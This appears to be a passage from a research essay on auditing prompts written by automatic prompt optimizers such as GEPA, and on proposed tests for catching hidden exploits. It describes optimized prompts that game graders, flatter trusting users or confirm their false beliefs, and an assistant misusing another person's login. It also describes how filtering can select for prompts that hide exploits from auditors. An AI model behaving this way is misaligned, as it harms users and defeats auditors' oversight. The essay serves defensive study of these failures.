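Even if an auditor understands how a prompt affects one model, the same prompt may affect another model differently. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) ran GEPA three times on instructions for an assistant that handles accounts on apps such as Gmail and Amazon. The instructions included four overlapping rules against using another person's login. The search rewarded only task success, but GEPA kept every safety rule word for word. A weaker model still misused someone's login under two of the three final sets of instructions. An auditor who checked only that the rules were still there would have approved all three.

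Some of that misuse may be due to the weaker model rather than to GEPA's changes. With Qwen3-30B, one of the weaker models in the study, no single rule was enough to prevent misuse. Comparing the starting and final instructions on the same weaker model would separate the two causes.

### Would a careful reader notice?

Because each search produces just one prompt, Biddulph and Carroll are optimistic that a person could read it, notice anything odd and consider whether it could be an exploit. The leftover phrases they found give this view some support. "RFID" is a strange word to recommend for a supportive conversation, and a mention of a grading script should make an auditor suspicious.

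A harmful phrase might not look odd. The researchers recognized these phrases after they had measured that hacking continued and knew what kind of hacking to look for. A reader without that information might think the jargon only affects tone. Readers are also least likely to notice phrases that look completely ordinary, so the known examples may be unusually easy to spot.

Singhal and colleagues found subtler cases, which they call prompt hacking, where a prompt looks reasonable but changes the output in ways nobody asked for. Some prompts change a number in the request. For example, if a user wants at least 300 words, the prompt might set the minimum at 400 to make sure the answer passes. Others ban many more words than the user did. An auditor can spot these changes only by comparing the prompt with the original request.

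Singhal and colleagues tuned a language model to detect prompt hacking and report that it flagged 86 percent of TextGrad's prompts and 37 percent of PrefPO's. These rates depend on the model's accuracy and its definition of hacking. But if they are roughly right, an auditor can't assume that reasonable-looking instructions are safe.

Long prompts are also harder to read carefully. Biddulph and Carroll developed a method that automatically removes the parts of a prompt that don't contribute to the reward. This made the rule about believers much easier to find, but it could also remove safety rules that the reward doesn't measure. During a search, So and colleagues suggest keeping safety text fixed, which would also make sense when shortening a prompt.

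How much these problems matter depends on the purpose of the audit. A developer who wants to find flaws in a reward function needs only one clear description of a real exploit. The developer could learn from a Hinted MMLU prompt that hints had leaked into the questions, or from a Word Chain prompt that the grader shouldn't see the model's self-criticism, and could fix either flaw before training any weights. Someone certifying that a deployed prompt contains no exploit needs a complete description, and the leftover phrases show that the prompt may not provide one.

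### Tests that could catch a leftover phrase

An auditor could test the jargon instruction by deleting it and measuring how often the model confirms a false belief. Replacing it with an instruction to use different professional jargon would show whether the particular words matter. The test has to measure the harmful behavior itself, because a score for tone or helpfulness might not change.

The comparison also needs enough conversations of the right kind. Suppose the model confirms 10 percent of trusting users' false beliefs without the instruction and 25 percent with it. An auditor would need about 100 conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. If the instruction raised the rate only to 15 percent, the auditor would need nearly 700 with each version. If the instruction changed only the model's replies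 to trusting users, including conversations with skeptics would make the effect harder to detect.

Deleting one phrase at a time can miss phrases that affect behavior if another phrase has the same effect. A study by So and colleagues examined the equivalent problem with safety rules. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of two rules was enough to prevent the misuse of logins, so deleting one caused almost no visible harm. In one experiment, an automatic process accepted three deletions in a row. The remaining instructions led to misuse in 2.5 percent of runs with the original model but 57.5 percent with Qwen3-30B.

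They could measure all 16 combinations of their four rules. A prompt with 20 sentences has more than a million combinations, so an auditor would need a shortcut, such as testing each sentence alone and also removing each from the full prompt. Melcer and colleagues did this with the sections of their prompt for Web of Lies. Testing two redundant phrases separately would reveal the effect of each, but this method would still miss phrases that work only together.

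An auditor can also repeat the search from different random seeds to see how much the results agree, as a commenter on the legibility study suggested. If five searches all produce a rule for flattering trusting users, the reward function probably encourages that flattery. If four prompts contain the rule and the fifth leads to just as much flattery without it, the auditor can examine the fifth more closely. But a phrase could also recur because the proposer model tends to write it, so some of the searches should use a different proposer.

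The most direct test of readability would be to ask people who don't know the reward function or the suspected exploit to predict the model's behavior from the prompt. They would see new conversations and predict which users the model would agree with, and the auditor would compare their predictions with the model's replies. If they did no better than people who hadn't seen the prompt, the prompt wouldn't be a useful record of that behavior, even if every sentence in it was clear.

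An auditor should be careful about using any of these checks as a filter. When only the reward determines which prompts survive, GEPA doesn't favor prompts that hide an exploit. But if a developer rejects every prompt that openly describes an exploit and keeps searching until one passes, any prompt that passes and still earns a high reward by hacking will be one that doesn't openly describe the exploit. Wahi discusses the general problem, in which people repair an evaluation and the next round of optimization adapts to the repair.

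### Proposers trained for reward

Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA write a completely unreadable prompt, and they don't expect similar methods to do so unless someone specifically trains the proposer to. Their expectation is plausible when the proposer is an ordinary language model, which writes readable instructions by default.

Researchers have begun to train proposers with reinforcement learning, using the target model's accuracy as the reward, and Biddulph and Carroll suggest such training as a way to improve prompt optimization. The proposer would then learn to write whatever earns a high score. Its prompts could become unreadable without anyone intending it, because a reward based only on accuracy doesn't penalize odd phrases that help.

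RLPrompt's strings of unrelated words show that this can happen, but RLPrompt chose only a handful of tokens for a small model, so it is weak evidence of how far a modern proposer would drift from fluent English. Whether current proposers write less readable prompts as they train for reward is still an open question. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by saving prompts from several stages of training and repeating the prediction test on each.

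One possible remedy is to give the proposer part of its reward when a separate model, given only the prompt, correctly predicts how the target will behave. Researchers took a similar approach in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility*. They trained a model to write solutions to grade-school math problems that weaker models could check, and studied whether this also made the solutions clearer to people. They describe a balance between performance and legibility. The prompts would still need testing on people, because two models may treat a phrase in a way that people wouldn't, as Gemma and Gemini did with "lack".
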